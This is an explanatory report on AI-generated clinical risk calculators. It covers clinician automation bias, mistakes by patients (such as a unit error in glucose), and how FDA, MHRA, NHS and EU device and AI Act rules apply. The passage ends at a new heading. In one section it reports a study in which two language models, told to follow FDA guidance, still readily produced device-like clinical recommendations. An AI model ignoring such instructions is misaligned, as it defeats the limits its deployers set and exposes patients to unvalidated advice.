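Both findings suggest that clinicians will be better at reviewing a calculator's inputs than its output. The surgeon can see that the patient is frail but is listed on the page as not frail. One physician in an interview study by Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) said they checked a chatbot's answer with "my own knowledge". This is a good way to catch a strange diagnosis or a missing risk factor, but few doctors know from memory whether a particular patient's risk is 6% or 12%.

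None of these experiments tested an AI-written risk calculator. In most of them, clinicians made a diagnosis, which the facts of a case can contradict. One patient's facts rarely show that a risk percentage is wrong, so clinicians may do worse with a faulty calculator than they did in these trials, unless the fault is in the calculator's inputs or rules.

### Patients who make their own calculators

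A patient who asks a chatbot for a calculator may have no clinician to review it. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reports that 16% of US adults consult an AI chatbot for health advice at least monthly, but not how many ask for a risk estimate. Patients often know more about their own history and symptoms than their medical record contains, but they are much less likely than clinicians to notice a clinical mistake.

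For example, the Korean retinopathy formula takes glucose in mg/dL, but laboratories in the UK and many other countries report it in mmol/litre. The 60-year-old with a glucose of 140 mg/dL would see 7.8 on a UK report. If that patient typed 7.8, the displayed chance of retinopathy would fall from 28% to 13%. A doctor who looked at the inputs would probably recognise that 7.8 was in the wrong unit, but a patient could easily accept 13% as good news and put off an eye examination.

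Some inputs also require clinical judgement. The HEART score depends partly on how suspicious the patient's history is, and patients who hope their chest pain is indigestion may rate their history as unsuspicious. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) warn in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* that a patient who emphasises a preferred explanation narrows the information available to the model and may steer its reasoning.

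The experiments on doctors don't show how patients would respond to a wrong result. A study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 found that AI explanations for diagnosing skin conditions affected clinicians and lay people differently, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Patients also find it hard to judge finished products. Seugling summarises a test in which ten consumer apps, given photographs of skin lesions from 193 patients, detected between 42% and 96% of the cancers and precancerous lesions. The researchers needed biopsy results to tell the good apps from the bad ones.

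## When is a risk calculator a medical device in the United States?

In the United States, a risk calculator is legally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. Many ad hoc calculators would fail at least one criterion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, will probably never contact their makers. The agency has chosen not to enforce the rules for some kinds of calculator, and it does not count doctors who make a tool for their own practice as manufacturers.

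### Intended use

The legal definition depends on intended use, meaning what the maker says or shows the product is for. Labels, advertisements and the maker's own statements count as evidence. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a light, which is a device if its maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients but not if the maker sells it for lighting up objects in general. A web page headed "Risk of serious complication after surgery" leaves little doubt about its purpose, and it makes no difference whether the page runs on a phone, a laptop or a remote server.

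When the FDA regulates a product as a device, the manufacturer generally has to register with the agency, list the product, and follow quality rules that include verifying and validating the software. The manufacturer must also report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. Most moderate-risk devices and all high-risk devices also go through FDA review before sale.

### The four criteria

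Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on January 6 and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. It does not bind the agency or the public, but it is the best available indication of what the FDA will enforce.

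The table applies the criteria to the surgeon's page, which estimates a complication risk from facts that the surgeon types in.

| Criterion | What it requires | The surgeon's page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Passes |
| 2 | It displays or analyses medical information | Passes if the inputs have accepted relevance |
| 3 | It supports a clinician's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without directing it | Doubtful, because it gives one specific result |
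| 4 | It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations | Depends on what the page discloses |

A calculator with typed inputs usually meets Criterion 1. A single blood pressure reading or glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. If the surgeon asked the AI model to add a feature that reads a scan or a heart tracing, the calculator would become a device regardless of its other functions.

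For criterion 2, the relevance of the inputs must be supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed research, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Age and frailty would easily qualify, but an obscure blood marker that the model picked because one small study mentioned it might not.

### What changed for risk scores in 2026

Until January 2026, the FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that "identifies a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" as giving a specific output, so the software failed the third criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) quote this sentence in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, an article on the FDA Law Blog, and point out that the new version of the guidance deletes it.

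In the new guidance, the FDA still doesn't accept that a risk score meets the third criterion. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, a stated choice not to enforce device rules on a product that may legally be a device. This policy fits software that recommends one antibiotic better than software that displays a 12% risk, because a percentage isn't a treatment option. The FDA's examples are therefore a better guide to risk scores than the policy's wording.

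| Software for clinicians | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain (BNP) | Enforcement discretion |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Regulated device |
| Does the same but also uses genetic variants without established relevance | Regulated device |
| Estimates deaths and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning and shared decisions | Enforcement discretion |
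| Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Regulated device |
| Detects sepsis from patient information and alerts staff | Regulated device |

The two regulated versions of the cardiovascular score count as devices for different reasons. One warns that a patient may have a heart attack within 24 hours. A doctor who sees that warning has to act at once, and the FDA thinks people rely on software more when they have little time to consider anything else. The other version uses genetic variants, and the doctor may have plenty of time but no accepted evidence that the variants matter.

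Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance gives no cut-off between 24 hours and the distant future. A surgeon's estimate of complications within 30 days falls between the two. It probably belongs with the lung transplant example, because the surgeon uses it to discuss consent days or weeks before the operation. The time available for the decision seems to matter more than how far ahead the calculator predicts.

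Under this reading, software that computes some familiar emergency scores may be a medical device. One of the FDA's examples of a regulated device is software that analyses findings from heart tracings and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. A web page that computes the HEART score, which uses a heart tracing and troponin, comes close to that description, even though doctors can add up the same points on paper.

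For a developer, enforcement discretion has much the same effect as falling outside the device definition, but it is less secure because, as Gonzalez and Newberger observe, the FDA can withdraw it. To bring software that meets all four criteria back under the device definition, the government would have to give notice, take comments, and find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

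### What a calculator should disclose

Enforcement discretion for risk scores still depends on the fourth criterion, which is the hardest for an ad hoc calculator. The clinician must be able to review the basis for the result and rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and what quality they should be
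- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of the studies that validated it
- facts about the individual patient that bear on the result, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

These are recommendations, and a developer may find another way to make independent review possible. An AI model can write the first two items in seconds. The fourth requires only some extra code, but a CURB-65 page that treats a blank urea box as normal without telling the user lacks that code. The third requires evidence, and what the developer can truthfully write depends on how the AI model produced the calculator.

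| Kind of AI-written calculator | Can the page describe the development data? | Can it report validation results? |
|---|---|---|
| Published score, unchanged | Yes, from the original study | Yes, if anyone has validated the score |
| Altered or combined score | Only for the original scores | Not for the new version |
| New score from memory | No, there are none | No |
| New score fitted to the user's data | Yes | Only if the user tested it |
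| Risk stated directly by the model | No, beyond a general description of the model | Only if someone tested that model and wording |

The FDA's example of a mammography tool suggests how much detail the agency expects in labelling. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for the doctor. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its labelling states its purpose, users and patients. The FDA still classes it as a device because the labelling doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, give details about whether the development and validation data were independent, or identify the variables that most influenced the result. There is far less to disclose about a score that a general model devised from memory.

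A surgeon could add a notice to such a page saying that an AI model chose the points and that nobody has tested them. A colleague could then review the basis for the score and see how weak it is. The statute requires only that the software enable an independent review, so a lawyer might argue that the notice satisfies it. The FDA would probably disagree, because it recommends providing validation results. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the guidance, also lists a lack of verification and validation among the features that keep software regulated.

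Conversely, if a general model correctly codes a well-studied, published formula but the page displays only the input boxes and a percentage, it probably fails the fourth criterion, since the doctor can't tell which formula is used. The maker could fix this by naming the study and the version of the score, summarising its validation and linking to the papers. Those additions wouldn't reveal a coding error, however, because a page can fully describe a good formula and compute a different one.

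### Simple calculations

Under a separate, older policy, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion for software that performs simple medical calculations taught in medical schools and routinely used in clinical practice. It compares such software to paper charts, spreadsheets and ordinary calculators. Its examples include body mass index, mean arterial pressure, estimated delivery date, the Glasgow Coma Scale for consciousness, the Apgar score for newborns and the NIH Stroke Scale.

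None of these examples gives the probability of an outcome, and most describe the patient's present condition, so they don't settle how the policy applies to risk scores. FDA's *Step 7*, part of an online questionnaire for developers, asks about simple calculations first. Only developers who answer "no" reach a later question about software likely to be the focus of FDA oversight, which performs patient-specific analysis and gives specific outputs for diagnosis or treatment. The same calculator could plausibly fit both descriptions.

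There is a good case for treating CURB-65 as a simple calculation, since doctors routinely add it up at the bedside. The case is stronger for a page that only adds up the points than for one that also displays a recommendation to admit the patient. The policy may also allow more urgent uses than the guidance on decision support does, because doctors use the Glasgow Coma Scale and the NIH Stroke Scale in emergencies.

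A formula with nine weighted inputs, such as the Korean retinopathy equation, looks much less like a simple calculation. A new score invented by an AI model can't qualify, however short it is, because medical schools don't teach it and doctors don't routinely use it.

### Calculators for patients

The third criterion covers only recommendations to healthcare professionals. Decision-support software for patients or their carers therefore doesn't qualify for the exclusion, even if it displays the same result and explanation as a version for doctors.

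The FDA doesn't enforce the rules for every such tool. The FDA's list of examples under enforcement discretion includes three that resemble what a patient might ask a chatbot to make:

- software that uses facts such as age, sex and behavioural risk factors to give screening and prevention advice from well-known authorities
- a checklist of common symptoms that lists possible conditions and advises when to consult a professional
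- a questionnaire about symptoms that recommends a type of healthcare facility.

A page that tells patients with diabetes how often an established guideline recommends an eye examination fits the first example. If the page instead used the Korean equation to display a 28% chance of retinopathy, it wouldn't fit, because it would give the patient a specific result that bears on diagnosis. The FDA focuses its oversight on software that analyses a patient's data and gives patients a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. A percentage alone is a borderline case, but adding "you should see an eye doctor this month" would make the page more like the software the FDA regulates.

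### Three versions of one calculator

The rules treat the three pages that the surgeon might ask a general model to write differently. The first page implements a published score for complications within 30 days. The second uses a new score that is easier to fill in, which the model creates without any data from the surgeon. The third is a version of the new score for patients to use at home.

| Version | Likely legal status | Would the FDA enforce the rules? |
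|---|---|---|
| Published score for clinicians | May fail criterion 3 | Probably not, if the page explains the score and its validation |
| New score for clinicians | Device, because it fails criterion 4 | It could |
| New score for patients | Device, because its users aren't clinicians | It could, and the case is stronger |

The published score closely resembles the lung transplant example. It supports planning and shared decisions, it uses ordinary clinical facts, and a doctor has time to look up the studies. If the AI model changed a cut-off or dropped an input while writing the code, the page would no longer compute the score its explanation describes. The surgeon might not know that the studies no longer supported the page's result, or that the page had lost its legal basis for not being regulated as a medical device.

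Citing papers about age and frailty isn't enough for the new score to meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor needs to review the basis for the 15% risk on the screen. If the surgeon later tested the score on several hundred patients and published the results, its legal position would improve even if the code stayed the same.

The patient version has the same weakness, and its users are less expert. A disclaimer that the page is "for information only" is unlikely to help if the rest of the page leads patients to judge whether an operation is safe.

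The FDA might have no interest in any of the three versions while the surgeon uses them only in their own practice, because of how the agency defines a manufacturer.

### Who is the manufacturer?

When several parties create a medical app, the FDA generally treats whoever wrote the initial specifications as the manufacturer, not a developer who only turns them into software. By this logic, a surgeon who asks an AI model for a complication calculator is the manufacturer, and the model is in the position of a hired programmer.

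The comparison is imperfect because a programmer would normally ask the surgeon which complications to count and which formula to use, whereas a general model often fills in these details itself. The surgeon had the original idea, but the outcome, inputs, weights and cut-offs may have come from the model. The 2022 policy predates this way of working and doesn't address a case in which the author has never seen most of the specifications.

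The surgeon may still avoid the duties of a manufacturer. The FDA exempts licensed practitioners who make or alter an app solely for their own professional practice and don't promote it for general use by others. In the FDA's example, "Dr. XYZ" makes an app that records heart tracings through a smartphone and gives it to patients. The doctor isn't a manufacturer, even if other physicians in the same group practice also give the app to their patients.

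A doctor who qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to register, list the product or submit it for review. The exemption concerns the maker's duties, so a calculator that is a device remains one. It applies whether the calculator is a carefully checked copy of CURB-65 or a score that a chatbot made up. Doctors who make such tools also don't have a manufacturer's duty to report problems, which helps explain why Alqheedan and Alzughaibi found no vibe-coded tool in the FDA's database of device problems.

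A surgeon can easily lose the exemption without noticing. Surgeons who email the calculator's link to a partner in the same practice are probably covered, but they probably aren't if they put the same link on a conference slide and invite the audience to use it.

It is less clear how the policy applies to hospitals. It refers to licensed practitioners and group practices, and a hospital that employs programmers to build a calculator for hundreds of doctors is not clearly either. One view is that a tool a hospital builds for its own patients is part of medical practice and not a product, because the hospital doesn't sell it and the doctors who use it are the hospital's own and are responsible for the care they give. The exemption for group practices rests on similar reasoning.

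That view is persuasive for a small team whose members know how their calculator works. It is less persuasive for a large hospital, where a doctor may know no more about a tool from the hospital's data department than about one from an outside company. If the formula is wrong, the patient faces the same risk either way. But a hospital, unlike a single surgeon, usually has enough past patients to test the formula.

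The company that sells the general-purpose model seems the least likely of the three to be the manufacturer of the surgeon's page. The FDA doesn't treat phone makers as device manufacturers just because people can run medical apps on their phones, and it excludes providers of general computing, hosting and software development kits. The model company can argue that it should be treated the same way, as can a platform such as Replit that hosts the page.

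The argument is weaker when a chatbot calculates a patient's risk itself. The FDA's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who creates software that gives users access to a medical device function through a website subscription or similar service. If a company advertised its chatbot as a way to find out your risk of a heart attack, it would be hard to call the chatbot a general tool. Without such claims, whether the chatbot is a medical device depends on how far a company's intentions can differ from what its product routinely does.

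### General models and the FDA

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) conducted an early test of whether general models avoid acting as medical devices, reported in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any language model for clinical decision support. They instructed two popular models to comply with the FDA's guidance, but the models still readily produced device-like decision support across a range of scenarios.

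The result shows that an instruction did not reliably limit what those models would do. It is weak evidence about current models, and the legal standard has since changed. The 2022 guidance treated a single specific recommendation as a device output, but the FDA would now tolerate some such recommendations to clinicians. Regulators still face the main difficulty, which is that in the same conversation one model can explain CURB-65, calculate a patient's score and advise whether to go to hospital.

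In August 2026, the FDA used a discussion paper to ask for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and isn't meant to change policy. The January guidance therefore still governs decision support for clinicians. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, says formal policy could be months or years away.

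The paper rates risk on two scales: how independently the software directs or takes action, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, reports that the paper's example of a non-directive output is a risk score for a future cardiovascular event. Software that tells a patient to seek emergency care is more directive.

A risk score's place on the first scale makes sense because a percentage leaves the decision to the reader. But the score isn't necessarily low risk overall, since a falsely low percentage can lead a patient to decide against a biopsy. The second scale should capture this harm. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that tools for patients may rank higher on that scale because patients can't check the output. It also reports that adding "talk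 to your doctor" would not make an output less directive.

The paper leaves the status of general models largely open, and Covington notes that it doesn't explain which functions count as devices. It proposes that manufacturers evaluate the finished device, not just the general model inside it. This would suit a company that builds a product on someone else's model, but an ad hoc calculator may have no such company behind it. The finished page may not contain an AI model either. A calculator that consists of a formula and some input boxes is ordinary software, so rules for devices that use generative AI might not cover it, even if generative AI wrote all of its code.

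Few regulated products exist for comparison. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics says the FDA cleared one, UpDoc, in December 2025. The two sources may differ on what counts as such a device, because Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol that clinicians supervise.

### Arguments for and against lighter rules

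Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the January 2026 changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The argument is strong for published scores. Doctors have added up risk scores on paper for decades without FDA permission, and doing the same sum on a web page can reduce arithmetic mistakes. Under the 2022 reading, even a careful copy of a well-validated score could be a device. A clinic that faced a full regulatory process for it might go back to memory or paper, which would not make patients safer.

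Lighter rules also let the FDA concentrate on software that could cause harm quickly. Sepsis alerts and 24-hour predictions remain regulated, and the Epic Sepsis Model's record suggests they should be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA to reserve the word "device" for software that meets the legal definition. The Chamber represents companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but its concern about delay is reasonable.

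The first objection is that the fourth criterion relies on clinicians as a safeguard, even though they are prone to automation bias and can't easily judge a percentage by eye. Published validation results would help, so the FDA's disclosure recommendations matter a great deal. But Gonzalez and Newberger think the 2026 version expects less detailed disclosure than the 2022 one did. They agree that the FDA was often too cautious about low-risk software, but worry that risk scores nobody has properly validated could endanger patients. They also note that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment.

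A wrong prediction can also cause harm when the decision isn't urgent. A wrong one-year risk of death could delay a referral for a lung transplant, and a wrong ten-year risk could leave someone without a statin. The doctor has time to review these predictions, but that time helps only if there is some evidence to review.

People also disagree about who should be responsible. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice conflicted. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That argument is good for a product that thousands of doctors use in the same form, but weaker for an ad hoc calculator, because the AI company doesn't know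 that the page exists or which patients it is for. The surgeon knows both but usually lacks the data to test the calculator.

For ad hoc calculators, the exemption for practitioners probably matters more than the 2026 guidance. The fourth criterion already separates a score with published evidence from one that a model invented. But a surgeon who uses the invented score only in their own practice doesn't have to register it or submit it for review, so the FDA would probably never learn that it exists. Requiring full review of every such calculator would be excessive. Any check on a calculator used in only one practice has to come from the people who make and use it, or from their hospital.

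## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union regulate risk calculators?

In the European Union, almost any software that estimates an individual patient's risk is a medical device, and most of it needs approval from an outside assessor. Great Britain usually doesn't count scores that the user can check by hand as medical devices, whether or not anyone has tested their predictions. Hospitals in both places can make their own tools under lighter rules, but the EU sets conditions that a clinician working alone with a chatbot would rarely meet.

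### The UK test: can the user check the result?

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In *Clinical calculators*, an appendix to its software guidance, the agency accepts that many calculators meet the legal definition of a device, but it doesn't require all of them to carry the UKCA mark, which shows that a product meets British rules. Whether a calculator needs the mark depends mainly on whether the intended user can easily verify the result.

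| Kind of calculator | MHRA's example | Likely to be a device? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up whole-number points | ABCD², for patients who have had a mini-stroke | No |
| Simple sum with a few variables | Parkland formula, for fluids after a burn | No |
| Longer sum with brackets | Clearance of aminoglycoside antibiotics | Yes, if the user can't easily verify it |
| Needs a scientific calculator or spreadsheet | Complex heart-risk scores | Yes |
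| Uses a linked table that the page doesn't display | None given | Yes |

CURB-65 belongs in the first row. The Korean retinopathy equation belongs in the fourth, because turning its sum into a probability requires an exponential function.

The test depends only on whether a doctor can check the calculation. If an AI model invents a score with four items worth one or two points each, a doctor can check the total in seconds, so a page that calculates it, like one for CURB-65, would probably not count as a medical device. A heart-risk equation that researchers have validated on a very large number of patients probably would, because few doctors can work it out by hand.

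The MHRA also tells makers of every type of calculator to give the formula and details of the source research. Reading the original study would reveal a wrong cut-off, such as the one for breathing rate in the Bugs and Drugs table, but checking the arithmetic wouldn't. A score written from memory has no source research to cite, so careful readers should be wary of it. However, the appendix doesn't treat a missing source as a reason to classify a simple score as a device.

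The MHRA also considers how numerate the intended users are when deciding whether a calculator is a medical device, because a surgeon may be able to verify a calculation that a patient can't. It expects evidence from user studies that the intended users can do so. Calculators tied to a specific drug or device are likely to count as medical devices, however simple they are. So are calculators that take data from an electronic patient record, if the user can't easily verify the data or the calculation, which was the weakness behind the QRISK2 error. Labelling a page "for educational purposes only" doesn't change its status if it still computes a result. The MHRA points out that an educational page can show worked examples instead.

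### What changed in the UK in 2025 and 2026

The MHRA has not revised this test for AI-written calculators. Its web page *Medical devices* (2014), which includes the appendix, was last updated in July 2023.

Since June 2025, makers of medical devices sold in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor them and report serious incidents, but these duties don't apply to calculators that fall outside the device rules. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, sets out a commission's recommendations on regulation over a product's whole life and responsibility across the health system. The existing rules apply until the government changes them.

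Even if a calculator is a medical device, its British registration may provide little evidence that it is accurate. Manufacturers of devices in class I, the lowest risk class, generally assess their own products. iatroX, a UK company with a class I AI reference tool, states on its website that registration is neither MHRA approval nor independent validation of each answer.

British device rules also apply mainly to products that makers supply to others. A hospital that builds a calculator and uses it only on its own patients generally doesn't need a UKCA mark. Such a calculator can still cause harm, and the professional body for medical physicists and clinical engineers warns that even small calculation scripts written in hospitals may be medical devices (IPEM, 2024). Northern Ireland follows EU rules, so a hospital in Belfast must meet the stricter conditions described below.

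### What the NHS requires of a hospital

NHS safety standards cover some of what the device rules leave out. *Medical Device Regulation*, a chapter in an online handbook for clinicians who write software, describes two that apply to most NHS systems, whether or not they are medical devices. DCB0129 applies to the software's maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. A hospital that adopts a calculator made by one of its own surgeons would probably have to meet both.

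Each standard requires three things:

- a clinical safety officer, a named and qualified person who is responsible for the safety case
- a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the organisation has done about it
- a clinical safety case, which sets out why the system is safe enough to use.

According to the handbook, a clinician who builds software alone can sometimes act as the safety officer, but only after formal training. For a CURB-65 page, the log might include a blank urea box being counted as normal, a wrong cut-off, and a failure to update the page to a new version of the score. It could also list "predicted risk too low for our patients". Listing this doesn't measure the error, but someone must then explain why the hospital considers the risk acceptable without local data.

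When the NHS buys a digital health product, it asks for a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) questionnaire, which covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, usability and whether the product works with other systems. Hospitals don't buy ad hoc calculators, so a surgeon's web page could spread through a department without anyone completing the questionnaire. A hospital can still use the questions, and should if the page stores patient data, but it can't do any of these checks unless the surgeon tells it that the page exists.

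### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, including prediction and prognosis. The label, instructions, promotional material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation define the intended purpose. The manufacturer is whoever makes the device, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. For the complication calculator, that seems to be the surgeon or the hospital, not the company that made the AI model.

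The main guide to the software rules is *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), by the MDCG, a group of representatives from the member states. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The group asks whether software does more than store, send or search for data, and whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients. A page that estimates an individual patient's risk meets both criteria, but one that shows a hospital's average complication rate doesn't meet the second, so it isn't a device. At this stage, the group doesn't consider how much harm the software could do.

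The MDCG's examples of devices include an app that estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from information that a lay user enters. The group revised its guidance in June 2025. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), an explainer by a company that sells compliance software, reports that the revision added examples and stressed the need for a clear intended purpose, but didn't change how the group decides what counts as a device.

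The EU has no clear counterpart to the MHRA's list of easily verified calculators, so a web page that adds up a CURB-65 score is probably a medical device under EU rules but probably not under the MHRA's. EFPIA (2024), the trade body for drug companies, complained that the EU's manual on borderline products gives no examples of calculations simple enough to fall outside the definition of a device. The definition could therefore be read as covering every formula in software, including those printed in national guidelines. EFPIA's members make dosing tools and would benefit from a narrower reading, but the complaint identifies a real difference between the EU and the UK.

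A calculator that depends mainly on laboratory results comes under a separate law on in vitro diagnostic devices, which has its own risk classes. That law probably covers a page for the CKD-EPI kidney equation but probably not one for CURB-65, because only one of CURB-65's five items is a blood test.

### Rule 11 and the risk classes

Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sets the risk class of most medical software according to the harm a patient could suffer if a decision were based on a wrong result.

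| What the software does | Class | MDCG's example |
|---|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor |
| The same, where a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb | Scores depression from a patient's symptoms |
| The same, where a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III | Analyses images to guide treatment of acute stroke |
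| Anything else with a medical purpose | I | Predicts fertile days to help a user conceive |

The chemotherapy example is only in class IIa, even though cancer can be fatal. The MDCG explains this with a grid that combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with how strongly the software determines care. Software that merely informs a doctor is in class IIa even if the condition is critical. Software that drives the next step in a critical condition is in class IIb, and software that diagnoses or treats one is in class III. The grid is only indicative. For CURB-65, a page that displays the points might be in class IIa, but the case for that class is weaker if the page adds "refer to critical care".

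Makers of class I software can mostly assess their own products, but from class IIa upwards, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government, must assess the device. The manufacturer must also support its medical claims with clinical evidence. Unlike the MHRA's arithmetic test, this requirement concerns validation, and an invented score can't meet it without patient data.

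The rule may soon change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making class I the default for medical software, with higher classes for listed situations. The law firm Covington thinks more software could fall into class I. But Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* warns that the wording is broad enough to put software back into class IIa just because doctors use it in "non-serious situations", and Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* also expects almost all medical software to stay in class IIa or higher. The proposal isn't law, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on it in December.

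### Calculators that a hospital makes for itself

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make a device for its own patients without involving a notified body or obtaining a CE mark (the EU's equivalent of the UKCA mark). The device must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, and the institution can't make it on an industrial scale. The table lists the main conditions and how far a clinician who writes a calculator with a chatbot would meet them.

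| Condition | One clinician with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| The institution doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity | Fails if the clinician shares the link with another hospital |
| It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system | Possible only through the hospital's system |
| It justifies why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs | Hard for a well-known score, easier for a rare operation |
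| It publishes a declaration about the device and explains any requirement not fully met | Needs the hospital's agreement |
| It documents the design, the manufacturing process and the performance data | Can keep the prompts and code, but a score from memory has no performance data |
| It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects faults | Needs a record of predictions and outcomes |

The institution must also give its national regulator information about the device on request. A clinician working alone would almost certainly not meet all of these conditions. A hospital could meet them if the clinician brought the calculator to a department that already builds devices. The work would be manageable for a careful copy of a published score, but for an invented score the hospital would have to run a validation study first.

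Under the third condition, a hospital may struggle to justify making its own version of a score if a company sells a CE-marked one, even if the hospital's version is correct and free. But the condition protects patients when the commercial product has better evidence, as assessed products often do.

EANM (2026), the European association for nuclear medicine, supports the MDR but considers certification too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and in-house devices. The Commission's proposal would loosen Article 5(5), which Gleiss Lutz explain would let a hospital transfer a device to another institution if this served public health, and report less to regulators. More hospitals could then test the same calculator, but a bad calculator could also spread faster.

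### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, data governance, human oversight, and tests of accuracy and robustness. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if a notified body must assess it, which for software generally means class IIa or above. If the reform of Rule 11 moved a calculator into class I, the AI Act's high-risk duties would therefore usually not apply to it either.

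These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. A table by Cooley shows that it delayed the duties for AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the duties could apply to an AI triage tool from the earlier date.

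The Commission had wanted to go further and remove medical devices from most of the AI Act. Parliament and the member states rejected this in May 2026, but gave the Commission power to limit the Act where device law already offers equal protection. The dispute has continued in the talks on the MDR. In a September 2026 press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, the German TÜV association warned against removing medical devices from the Act. Some of its members earn fees as notified bodies, so they have a stake in the outcome.

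Many ad hoc calculators may not be AI systems at all. The EU AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and a page that adds up fixed points does not do this. The Act's introductory text also excludes systems that follow rules defined only by people. CURB-65 fits that exclusion, but a score whose points came from a chatbot does not, so its status is less certain. The better reading is that it is still ordinary software, because the AI model has no role once a patient's data is entered. A chatbot that states a patient's risk directly is clearly an AI system.

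### General models whose makers disclaim medical use

Under both UK and EU law, whether a product is a medical device depends first on what its maker intends it for, so a company that sells a general model and tells users not to rely on it for medical decisions has a good argument that the model isn't a device. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) similarly treats email as a general communication tool, not a device, even though hospitals use it to send patient records. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that equipment for recording electrical signals from the body is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The maker in that case denied any such purpose.

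There is also a practical argument for not regulating general models as medical devices. A manufacturer has to show that a device performs as intended, and nobody could do this for every medical question a user might type into a chatbot. If the whole model were classed as a device, its maker might block medical questions, including harmless requests to explain what CURB-65 measures.

The argument for treating general models as medical devices is that a disclaimer doesn't change what the software does. Two programs could give the same patient the same 12% risk, but only the one whose maker admits a medical purpose would need evidence. That rewards companies for denying a use they know to be common. An older edition of the MHRA's UK guidance, *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*, suggests a way to classify software by function. Software that only supplies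 reference information may not be a device, because the clinician relies on their own knowledge, but software that performs a calculation may be one if the clinician doesn't review the underlying data.

The MHRA's refusal to accept an "educational purposes only" notice on a working calculator supports the same conclusion, but it concerns tools built to calculate, and applying it to every general model would be a stretch. As in the United States, a disclaimer in the terms of use should carry little weight if the company advertises the model for estimating health risks. The advertised feature could then be the device, with a purpose narrow enough to test. Without such advertising, current law probably doesn't cover the model, and whoever made the page is responsible for the calculator.

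### One invented score under both systems

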